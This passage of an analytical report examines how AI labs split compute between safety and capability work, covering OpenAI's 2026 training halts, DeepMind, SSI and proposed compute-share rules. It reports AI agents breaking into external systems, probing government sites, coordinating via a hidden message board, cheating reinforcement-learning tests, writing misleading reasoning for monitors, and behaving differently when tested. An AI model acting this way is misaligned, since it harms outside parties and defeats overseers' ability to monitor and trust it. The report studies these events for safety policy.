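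*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed several summer incidents involving government websites. OpenAI later said the halt had begun five days before that disclosure. Outsiders relying on the news would therefore have misidentified both the incident that persuaded OpenAI to stop and the date it stopped.

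The September halt also interrupted safety work, because it covered evaluation. Researchers have to run a model to test whether it deceives people, and for 11 days they presumably couldn't run the most capable ones. In August, OpenAI had kept running smaller evaluations to check its safeguards. The September halt may still have been right, since testing a model that can escape is itself dangerous. But someone who wants more safety research and someone who wants fewer risky experiments could reasonably have disagreed about it, even if neither cared about products.

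Three days before work resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes AI behave in ways that are hard to anticipate.

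If OpenAI follows this through, the people who want to continue a run will have to show in a safety case that it is safe, whereas normally a researcher who wants to stop a run has to convince executives that it is dangerous. The people who know most about a run also want it to go ahead, a problem Milgrom and Roberts described, so the reliability of a safety case depends on the people who check it.

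By November, OpenAI required one safety review before employees could use a research model and another before its release. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for longer because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI trained frontier models without live internet access, and a system called Control Room could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If a model reached the internet, the system would pause the work automatically.

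In August, staff had half an hour to discuss an alarm, and a research manager might have pressed them to let an expensive job finish. By November, the most serious kind of incident paused the job automatically, so any argument would come afterwards, over whether to restart it.

### Researchers who can afford to object

According to Fortune, some in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company employees. OpenAI's first emergency stop came immediately after the break-in and before the letter, so the letter can't have caused it. The letter may have made the later, more expensive pauses easier to defend.

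The letter had support in management as well as among staff. Pachocki, one of the two people who divide OpenAI's research compute, signed it. In September he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Unlike the Superalignment team, researchers who wanted a pause therefore already had an ally who helped decide how compute was divided.

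Other signatories were more alarmed. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Researchers could press their case because they would be hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group with pay packages that had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to criticise the industry on X. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the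 August pause.

The researchers' clearest success was political. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. An elite researcher's pay could be several times that amount, so dropping the donation would have been a cheap way to keep even one. Employees also told Curi they had helped move OpenAI away from resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

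OpenAI replied that internal debate is "a good thing", but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy positions. That explanation is hard to separate from staff pressure, because the researchers were looking at the same technology. Curi's sources also said that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. That motive would explain support for state bills without any pressure from staff, but it explains the cancelled donation less well.

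Some researchers have more of this bargaining power than others. Losing the people who make its models more capable would hurt a lab most, so a capability researcher who threatens to leave over safety may have more influence than a safety researcher who does the same. If a lab's best-paid researchers wanted to go faster, they would put pressure on it to do so. Staff pressure therefore can't replace a rule, although it happened to favour caution in 2026.

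Staff pressure could also make a company harder to deal with. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies opposed proposals at some times and supported them at others. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington, while a White House official called the company an incredible partner. A government that wants OpenAI to sign an agreement may consider the company unreliable if it changes its position, even to a safer one.

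### Three dismissals

On 1 October, the day the second halt ended, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi interpreted the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent.

The company's stated reason concerned information rather than opinions, and it could be true. A lab whose models have just broken into another company has good reason to worry about who can see its security weaknesses. Prominent researchers had also criticised company strategy in public for months, which suggests that criticism alone did not usually get people sacked. But the information that would best support a safety complaint, such as a record of a model escaping, is often sensitive, so an employee who followed the secrecy rules could be unable to show outsiders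 why a model worried her.

The dismissals may therefore have silenced people who had done nothing wrong. The November rules let employees flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure instead of leaking it, and the Safety Advisory Group would settle any disagreement about whether to publish. But the group consists of OpenAI leaders, so the company would still decide whether to release information that could embarrass it.

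### The argument over stronger models

The Financial Times reported rifts at both OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn over how to carry out a slowdown. On 24 November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) described a deeper disagreement, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest unreleased models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

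The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are also better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning, and the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. This is a problem for the new safeguards, which rely partly on reading that reasoning.

Employees were debating two responses that would move compute in opposite directions. If a lab keeps a new model for internal use, it could give research the chips it would have needed to serve that model to customers, and the model could help researchers build an even stronger one. The public would face less risk of misuse, but the lab might advance faster. If the lab stops training stronger models, chips become available for customers or safety work, and its capability researchers lose their main project. Two employees who both say a model is too dangerous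 to release could therefore disagree about what the lab should do next.

Money adds to the disagreement, because a lab has to pay for training a model even if it never sells access to it. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. The two dozen sources could have been a small minority, since the two companies employ thousands of people and the most worried are the most likely to talk to a reporter. But their accounts are harder to dismiss than a single resignation such as Coxon's, and they were describing an ongoing argument rather than their reasons for leaving.

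OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This addresses the complaint about release but not the one about training. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training, and cited the delayed pre-training run as evidence that Anthropic may hold back even when it is costly. The six-week delay is a better answer to employees who want training slowed, but it won't satisfy those who want it stopped.

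### Whether the friction helped

OpenAI's leaders could decide within hours to halt a training run for two weeks, and the delay would then be intended, not a sign of a stalled decision. Friction would be to blame only if they had spent those two weeks arguing about whether to stop. There is little sign of this in either halt. In July OpenAI stopped risky jobs immediately, and in August it acted on Astra before it was certain that the model had reached the critical level.

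OpenAI began monitoring all training and inference in which models used tools only after its models had broken into other companies' systems, more than two years after Leike had called for more effort on monitoring. According to Forlini, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face break-in, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. Leike's warning was general and doesn't prove that his plans would have caught the agents.

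After the pauses, Roon, a commentator on X whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether they were a success for the letter. He added, "Next time let's do it proactively", meaning before an incident forced a pause. By that standard, OpenAI did better in September, when its own monitors raised the alarm, though a model had already reached the internet.

Staff pressure most plausibly improved the decisions that followed the crisis, including OpenAI's support for outside audits and perhaps the length of the August pause. It seems to have worked because executives feared losing people and Pachocki already agreed with much of what the researchers wanted. Both sides could appeal to the shared mission, but Leike had also appealed to it in 2024 and lost the argument.

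## Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence: two other ways to organise the work

OpenAI and Anthropic have to sell access to their models to pay for research. Google DeepMind belongs to a company that earns most of its money in other ways, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has tried to avoid selling anything. Comparing them with OpenAI and Anthropic helps show which disputes come from needing customers and which would happen anyway.

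### One pool of chips at Google

Until April 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran two large AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. It then merged them into what chief executive Sundar Pichai called "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google". Google said the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Hassabis, who became head of the combined lab, gave staff a reason for urgency by recalling that many people had thought general AI was decades away when DeepMind began in 2010.

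The scaling law that Amodei's group published in 2020 gives a rough estimate of how much pooling compute helps. If two equal labs combine their chips for one training run, compute doubles and the loss falls by about 3.4%. This is a modest but real advantage for the biggest model. However, somebody then has to decide whose idea gets the big run, while two labs with separate budgets can each pursue the idea they prefer.

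Van den Steen's model predicts that merging two different cultures brings more lobbying and monitoring but also more experiments. The predicted lobbying and monitoring fit what researchers have said about Google since 2023, including Dai's story of projects paused for a quarter. The prediction of more experiments fits less well, because the same researchers complained that chips were hard to get for work unrelated to Gemini. This is only a rough test, since nobody has published a count of experiments before and after the merger.

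By August 2026 Google had concentrated authority further. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run Google DeepMind and report to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept an advisory role on models and research. Because Kavukcuoglu now runs both research and the app, he can settle disputes between them quickly, but he is also responsible for an app with more than 950 million monthly users.

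Jeff Dean, who had proposed pooling compute years earlier, left at the same time to start a public benefit corporation with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google became a founding investor, which gave it a stake in the results. This was a much friendlier way for a senior researcher to pursue his own agenda than the 2020 split at OpenAI.

PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. The newspaper presented this as part of an overhaul of research strategy. The scientists may still be doing similar work in other teams, but AlphaFold's success evidently didn't guarantee its team's independence.

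### A small safety team with enough chips

DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since 2016. It is now called the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, and Rohin Shah leads it. In 2024 the team said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who counted as a member, after growing by more than a third in each of two years. Its interpretability group had about eight members in mid-2025. In December 2025, Shah said his team was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI were.

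These numbers leave out a lot of safety work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team once did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. That work has since spread across a huge number of Google teams. Google's security staff also help build the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company.

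In early 2025 the safety team said that a lack of compute was not holding up any of its projects. Shah guessed that a given percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in chips. Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)* still listed "substantial amounts of compute" among the reasons to join. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers, by contrast, said that executives routinely refused their requests for compute.

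Both of Google DeepMind's statements come from recruitment posts, which are meant to make the team attractive to applicants. A team can also have more chips than its staff can use simply because it is small. If Google doubled the number of safety researchers, they might start to find compute scarce. There appears to be no public figure for the share of Google DeepMind's compute that goes to safety. Google's executives rank the largest projects and Brin sometimes intervenes, but there appears to be no public account of who approves requests from Shah's safety team or how they decide.

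Researchers on the team have mostly chosen their own projects. Shah said in early 2025 that they had to convince him a project could plausibly help and find enough colleagues willing to work on it. He guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities. This system lets researchers pool their time behind an idea they like, much as Google Brain's old market let researchers there pool their chips.

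Because their team shares a mission, Farquhar and Shah write, "we can coordinate in ways that other teams struggle to". They add that members disagree significantly about the details and the best plan. But the team also looks for people who think that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and the post describes the team's research approach partly to attract candidates who already like it. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the easy coordination comes from the mission, from hiring people with similar beliefs, or from having a few dozen people instead of thousands.

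The team's record on sparse autoencoders is better evidence than its recruitment post. The interpretability group had concentrated on these tools, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. When the group tested them on practical tasks, the results were mostly negative, and it moved most of its effort to other topics. A team protecting its own agenda would have looked for a new reason to continue. But the researchers kept their jobs and their budget, so this change was easier than giving chips to another team would have been.

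### Gaining influence without a veto

Shah's team cannot stop Google from training or releasing a model. He told Rob Wiblin in December 2025, on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the team's role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan. If she agrees, she can recommend to the next level up that Google not launch the model, though Pichai can overrule them all.

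Shah objected to the idea that a safety team and its company are adversaries and that the team therefore needs a veto. He thinks outsiders would make better predictions about AI companies if they treated them as apathetic, though he believes the people in them do care. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed, languages and following instructions. A change that improves safety may unexpectedly damage one of the others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

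This kind of friction can arise without a quarrel, even when everyone involved wants safe AI. Suppose a change requires agreement from several teams, and each is 90% likely to agree, independently of the others. The change has an 81% chance of going ahead if it needs two teams, but only a 35% chance if it needs ten.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability group, gave similar advice when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. He said that people who decide what goes into a model ask whether a technique solves a problem they care about, whether it harms performance, how much computation it needs and how hard it is to add. A filter that reads only the model's text output is fairly easy to add. A method that changes the model's internal calculations requires changing code that many other teams use, and those teams may resist even if the method needs very little extra computation.

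In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that large companies "are not efficient markets internally". Useful changes often go undone because nobody has the job of looking for them, and a safety team can get some of them adopted without defeating anyone. He recommended three ways to do so:

- find colleagues who want the same technique for their own reasons, even commercial ones;
- write the code first, so that a busy engineer only has to accept it;
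- earn a reputation as a neutral technical adviser who will call a scare story a scare story.

Much of this is influence activity in the economists' sense, since it takes time away from research. But it is closer to the useful kind, because decision makers get working code and honest estimates. Nanda also said that only a few senior people do most of the persuading, while everyone else produces the evidence they need. This division limits the time taken from research but makes the team dependent on those few. Dragan, for instance, moved from heading safety to co-leading Gemini's post-training, which gave Shah's team an ally with authority over the model, though one who must also consider everything else the model has to do.

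Risk policies can help a safety team by creating what Nanda called "managed crises". When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for hacking ability, people at Google became much keener to develop safeguards, because the company had already said it would have them ready at the next threshold. Shah and Farquhar give the example of installing probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. This affected many parts of Google's systems, and the policy's advance notice helped get it done.

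In the earlier model of two teams competing for chips, following Nanda's advice raises b, the value that each team places on the other's work. Lobbying falls because the people who build Gemini also want what the safety team is offering. But the safety team risks drifting towards whatever Gemini needs this year. Shah and Farquhar say that they used to avoid the Gemini teams' current priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future dangers. They now work on aligning current models, because they think these resemble the systems that will soon speed up AI research. That is a good scientific reason, but a large product company would also pull them in this direction. They admit to the opposite mistake too, saying that their focus on future systems probably made them late to some useful work on present ones.

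Shah's beliefs may make the arrangement easier to accept. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify his career but doesn't expect it by default. Hubinger at Anthropic publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. A researcher who held that view might find an advisory role much harder to accept.

Shah would also rather settle disagreements with experiments than with campaigns. He likes the idea that opponents can gather evidence together because each expects it to prove them right, which is the motive for experimenting in Van den Steen's model. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds about safety. Shah remembers nearly all of them naming an advance in capabilities, such as GPT-4. If that is typical, beliefs inside a lab may converge as models improve, regardless of what the safety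 team argues.

### Limits on publishing

Scientists at Google DeepMind compete for permission to publish as well as for chips. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", meaning the Google research behind modern language models (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

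A researcher whose paper is delayed by six months loses credit if somebody else publishes first. The delay may still be sensible, given that Google published the transformer and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. People who want to slow the AI race might also prefer labs to keep such methods private.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also relays researchers' claims that the lab held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is more worrying for safety, because safety researchers study such weaknesses and a rule against publishing them could affect them most.

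All three accounts depend on the same newspaper investigation. The safety team's output also suggests that any such rule had exceptions. By July 2026 the team had published a finding that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, along with work on evaluating stealth and on monitoring a model's reasoning. We can't tell from the published papers how many others the lab blocked, but the team could clearly publish some results that were awkward for Google.

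### Safe Superintelligence: one goal and no product

Sutskever founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor and former head of AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said in their announcement that a single focus would spare the company management overhead and product cycles, and that its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to develop safety and capabilities together while keeping safety ahead. SSI therefore has no separate safety team that could lose chips to other teams, but outsiders also cannot work out what share of its compute and staff goes to safety.

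SSI has no revenue to pay for compute, but Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that its rivals' advantage in research compute was much smaller than it looked. SSI had raised $3 billion, he said, and although its rivals had far more, they had earmarked much of it for inference. They also needed engineers and salespeople, and spent part of their research on product features. Patel objected that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that large labs split their compute among many lines of work.

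His arithmetic is only partly right. If SSI spent all $3 billion on compute over three years, and nothing on salaries, it would have $1 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Excluding inference therefore narrows the gap from nearly seven to one to about five to one. SSI would match OpenAI on the remaining research only if four-fifths of OpenAI's research compute went to product features or other work that SSI could skip.

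The gap had grown by 2026. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, more than half of it on research and development. Its research and development compute therefore cost at least $8.9 billion a year at that rate, or about nine times what SSI could afford in this example. SSI's entire $3 billion would have covered about four months of that spending at most. SSI may have raised more since Sutskever gave his figure, but it would need several billion dollars a year to keep the ratio from getting worse.

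Sutskever's point about splitting compute is stronger. If a rival with nine times as much research compute divides it equally among nine agendas, each gets as much as SSI can give to one. Chen's description of OpenAI in 2026 implies something like nine to fifteen main agendas, so SSI might match the budget of a typical one. However, OpenAI reserves large blocks of compute for the methods it expects to scale best, so its favourite agenda gets far more than an equal share. Its teams can also build on one another's results and start from a frontier model trained on another team's budget.

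Sutskever also doubted that a new idea needs the largest possible experiment. He pointed out that AlexNet, the image-recognition system he co-created in 2012, used two graphics chips, and that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64. These examples show that small experiments can reveal important ideas. But they are famous because they worked, and both date from when the largest models were small. SSI would find it hard to test an idea whose benefits appear only in very large models, or a safety method meant for such models.

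### Gross's departure and the state of the company

Gross left SSI for Meta in June 2025, a year after the company began. Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. Sutskever told Patel that Meta had offered to buy SSI while SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, and that he refused but Gross "in some sense said yes". According to Sutskever, Gross gained a lot of cash from the move and was the only person at SSI to join Meta.

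This is one side's account, and Gross spoke warmly of the company when he left. The case is still useful because SSI had no products to argue about and, as far as outsiders could tell, only one research agenda. It lost one of its three founders over whether to sell the company, a question that a research mission doesn't settle.

There is little reliable information about SSI's staff, finances or research at the end of 2026. Press reports put its staff at about 20 in early 2025, and by that November it had released no model and published no research. Most of what outsiders know comes from Sutskever, who has money and a reputation at stake. Because the company is so small and secretive, the lack of reported quarrels is almost no evidence that it has little internal friction.

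Sutskever was also less sure about avoiding products than he had been in 2024. He told Patel that going straight to superintelligence still had merit, because it kept the company out of a commercial race that forces difficult trade-offs. But he gave two reasons he might change the plan: superintelligence could take a long time to build, and people need to see powerful AI to understand it. If SSI releases a product, it will have to divide its chips between customers and research, as other labs do.

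### What each design leaves to fight about

Google can fund Gemini's development from advertising revenue, so Gemini doesn't have to earn back the cost straight away. Research still competes with products for compute, because hundreds of millions of people use Gemini and Google's other businesses want it too. SSI avoids this competition as long as it has no customers. OpenAI's researchers, who complained of losing compute to ChatGPT, might prefer either arrangement.

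Competition between agendas is harder to remove. Google has so many agendas that its executives must keep choosing between them, and the merger made each choice bigger. SSI avoids this competition by pursuing the approach Sutskever believes in. A researcher there who came to doubt it could try to persuade him or leave, and the company would have few other projects to fall back on if he was wrong. In Van den Steen's terms, SSI probably makes decisions quickly and has little lobbying, but runs fewer experiments that might expose a mistake.

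Each lab also depends on someone else's money. Pichai can change Google DeepMind's leadership and overrule its safety team. SSI's investors have less direct control, but SSI has no revenue, so it has to go back to them whenever its cash runs low, and they have no sales figures to judge it by. SSI also depends partly on Google. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Alphabet had invested in SSI and that Google was supplying it with chips. Google would gain if SSI succeeded, but it is also selling SSI chips that its own researchers complain they can't get enough of.

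Google DeepMind's safety team has lasted for a decade, through a merger and several changes of strategy. DeepMind, like OpenAI, began with a safety mission, and Shah told Wiblin that this mission was one of Hassabis's reasons for founding it. But over part of the same period OpenAI created and disbanded Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, so a founding mission doesn't by itself keep safety teams in place. Google's stable income may have helped protect DeepMind's team, partly because such a large company can easily overlook a few dozen salaries. This arrangement has been tested less than OpenAI's, since Shah's team has not publicly demanded a fifth of Google's chips.

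## Proposals to set compute shares by rule

At all four labs, executives or founders decide how much compute safety research gets. Outside researchers have proposed several rules that would take part of that decision away from them.

The best-known early proposal came from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues released in 2023 and the journal Science published in its final form in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, but gave no calculation for that figure. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and thought the open problems were unlikely to resolve themselves as models improved. One co-author, Anca Dragan, later ran safety at Google DeepMind.

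Bengio and colleagues counted a wide range of work toward their target, including reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse. The target is a share of the budget, which includes salaries, so a lab could meet it partly by hiring. But suppose compute takes 60% of a lab's research budget and staff take 40%. If safety gets 6% of the compute, as Anthropic estimated for itself, about three-quarters of the payroll would have to go to safety for it to reach a third of the budget.

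### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The proposals of 2026 set shares of compute instead, and most of them also aim to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, published *How to pace the US frontier* in August, a week after the employees' letter. The group suggested that the US government require each frontier lab to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. Labs could keep earning money because most of their compute would serve customers.

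The group wanted the full rule in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. It proposed starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if labs secretly spent all of it on capabilities, and raising the minimum as the rule proved effective.

The plan's most original idea was to require labs to publish the results and nearly all the code from their safety compute, rather than have a regulator separate safety research from capability research. A regulator would struggle to tell them apart because it knows less than the lab and most research probably mixes the two. A lab that used its safety compute to improve its models would be paying for work that every competitor could use. Anthropic's Hubinger inspired this part of the plan.

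A lab that must publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. It also assumed that 25% of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on capability research, which would effectively give capability research twice its official share.

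The group admitted that a constant share causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. Delay would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. The group would prefer a limit on risk, for example a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. But a risk limit depends on the opinions of assessors. Companies would lobby them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder but apply to every company in the same way.

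Other proposals would take effect only when AI reaches a certain level of ability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), proposes that labs give safety a quarter of their compute once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The 25% figure comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. To choose the score, ptd assumed that danger doubles with every five points, which would make a model at 205 about 150 times as dangerous as one at 169. Multiplying the $3 billion to $6 billion of damage from a 2026 hack by 150 gives $450 billion to $900 billion, a range that includes the estimated $700 billion cost of Chernobyl.

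This reasoning is weak, as its author partly concedes. A nuclear plant's safety systems resemble monitoring more than research, and nothing suggests that danger doubles so regularly. The proposal's main attraction is that a lab might agree to it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also favours a conditional rule. Once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, policy would encourage labs to move compute and staff from the risky work to safety or to wider use of existing AI.

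This variety supports Leicht's complaint in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that people endorse pacing without knowing what it means. He thinks any particular mechanism is much harder to defend, because all the available ones have flaws.

### Counting the compute

A rule that sets compute shares requires someone to measure them. Larsen and Dean, whose hypothetical lab appears earlier in this report, published the most detailed method for doing so in November 2026.

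Each lab would log every job on its chips, recording which person or AI agent started it, how long it ran, on what type of chip, and with what code and data. The lab would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, so that it couldn't meet a safety target by counting hours on old chips, like those Superalignment reportedly got, as equal to hours on new ones.

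AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs. Work that improves capabilities at all would count as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. Chips that are switched off, broken or held as spares would go into a separate idle category.

Every two weeks the lab would publish the shares, its conversion rates and an estimate of its error, and an outside auditor would check them. The lab would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the work it had classed as non-capability research, with the biggest projects the most likely to appear. If a lab had mislabelled 10% of that compute, the chance of at least one mislabelled project in the sample would be

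1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If the lab had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 45% in one report and 84% over three. A reader would still have to recognise the project from the lab's own description.

Larsen and Dean illustrate a slowdown with these shares of a lab's compute:

| Use | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
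| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability research's share of compute falls by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers and only seven to other research. If all of that other research is about safety, safety's share of research compute still rises from 6% to 35%, partly because capability research has shrunk so much. That would meet a demand for a third.

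They roughly estimate that a tighter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration in which AI improves itself) by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover and are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan.

### How a lab could cheat

Lifland says the auditor has to check two things: that the chips it can see are doing what the lab reports, and that the lab has no other chips. A lab could cheat on the first check by labeling capability research as something else, and on the second by having another company do the work on that company's machines. Executives could lie, or employees could deceive the executives.

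Some of this could happen without anyone deciding to cheat. A manager who has to stay under a limit will tend to find the most generous reading of every doubtful case reasonable. Larsen and Dean want labs to publish their figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties, such as financial reports. A chief executive who could be liable for the numbers would probably have staff check them carefully.

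They say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a lab were trying hard to cheat. If this means 6% of the lab's total compute, the error matters more under tighter limits, so those limits need better audits. Under a 20% cap, a cheating lab could use 26%, which is still far below 66%. Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, capability research could rise from 5% of compute to 11%, more than double what the rule allows.

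A badly designed rule for counting compute could also make labs less safe. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that accounting standards should not discourage companies from reducing risk. For example, a rule might count monitoring, which at OpenAI adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers, against the cap on capability research. A lab could then make room for another experiment by monitoring less. Larsen and Dean avoid part of this problem by giving misuse classifiers their own category.

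Lifland argues that it would not be enough for auditors to watch for big training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods while a lab was barred from training, and the lab could use them all at once when it was allowed to train again. A cap on research compute also slows the search for those methods.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model of how to get more chips for safety research. It compares taking them from customers with taking them from capability research.

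The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. But it may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, and customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during those 18 months, or about two months of average service.

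The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute spent on it, so halving that compute slows the research by 29%. This delays its completion by only 4.1 months, because the lab's total compute doubles every six months and the slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

The chance of catastrophe in a given month, if none has happened yet, is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

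Here h is the monthly risk from having models of a given ability, and k is the risk from each step up in ability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h but gives S more time to grow before the most dangerous models arrive.

Safety knowledge grows at a monthly rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s/5%),

where s is safety's share of compute. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, for example what a lab learns from its deployed models. Tripling s raises the rate of learning by only 37%.

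The value of customers' services also rises with the square root of their compute. If their share falls from 45% to i, they keep √(i/45%) of the value. The regulator can let this fall to 88.5%, so i can be as low as

45% × 0.885² ≈ 35.2%.

The other 9.8 percentage points go to safety research, whose share rises from 5% to 14.8%. In Gan's main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

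Spending the safety compute early lowers it further, to 51%. The best schedule Gan tested starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and falls back to 5% by halfway through the advance in capabilities. Early on, the lab has fewer chips and weaker models, so customers lose less when it diverts a given share to safety. Safety knowledge gained early also reduces risk at every later stage.

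With a starting catastrophe probability of 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The probability is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, and the schedule cuts H by about 49% in both cases. The proportional cut had to be the same because Gan scaled the hazard down and left the effect of safety research unchanged, so the second result does not separately confirm the first.

### What finishing is worth

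If the lab takes chips from customers, they lose services at once. If it takes chips from capability research, customers still lose services, because better models arrive later. The lab also takes longer to reach the model's endpoint, where it no longer needs capability research, which would free half of its chips for other uses.

The cheaper source therefore depends on how many of those freed chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, their share would jump to 95% at the end, and every month of delay would be expensive. If the chips were unsuitable for serving customers, their share would stay at 45% and delay would cost much less. Gan's estimates for a small increase in safety compute, starting from the 14.8% share, are:

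| Source of the extra safety compute | Hazard removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use none of them | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research are equally good options when customers would get 63.5% of compute at the end. If customers would get more than that, the compute should come from them. If they would get less, some should come from capability research too.

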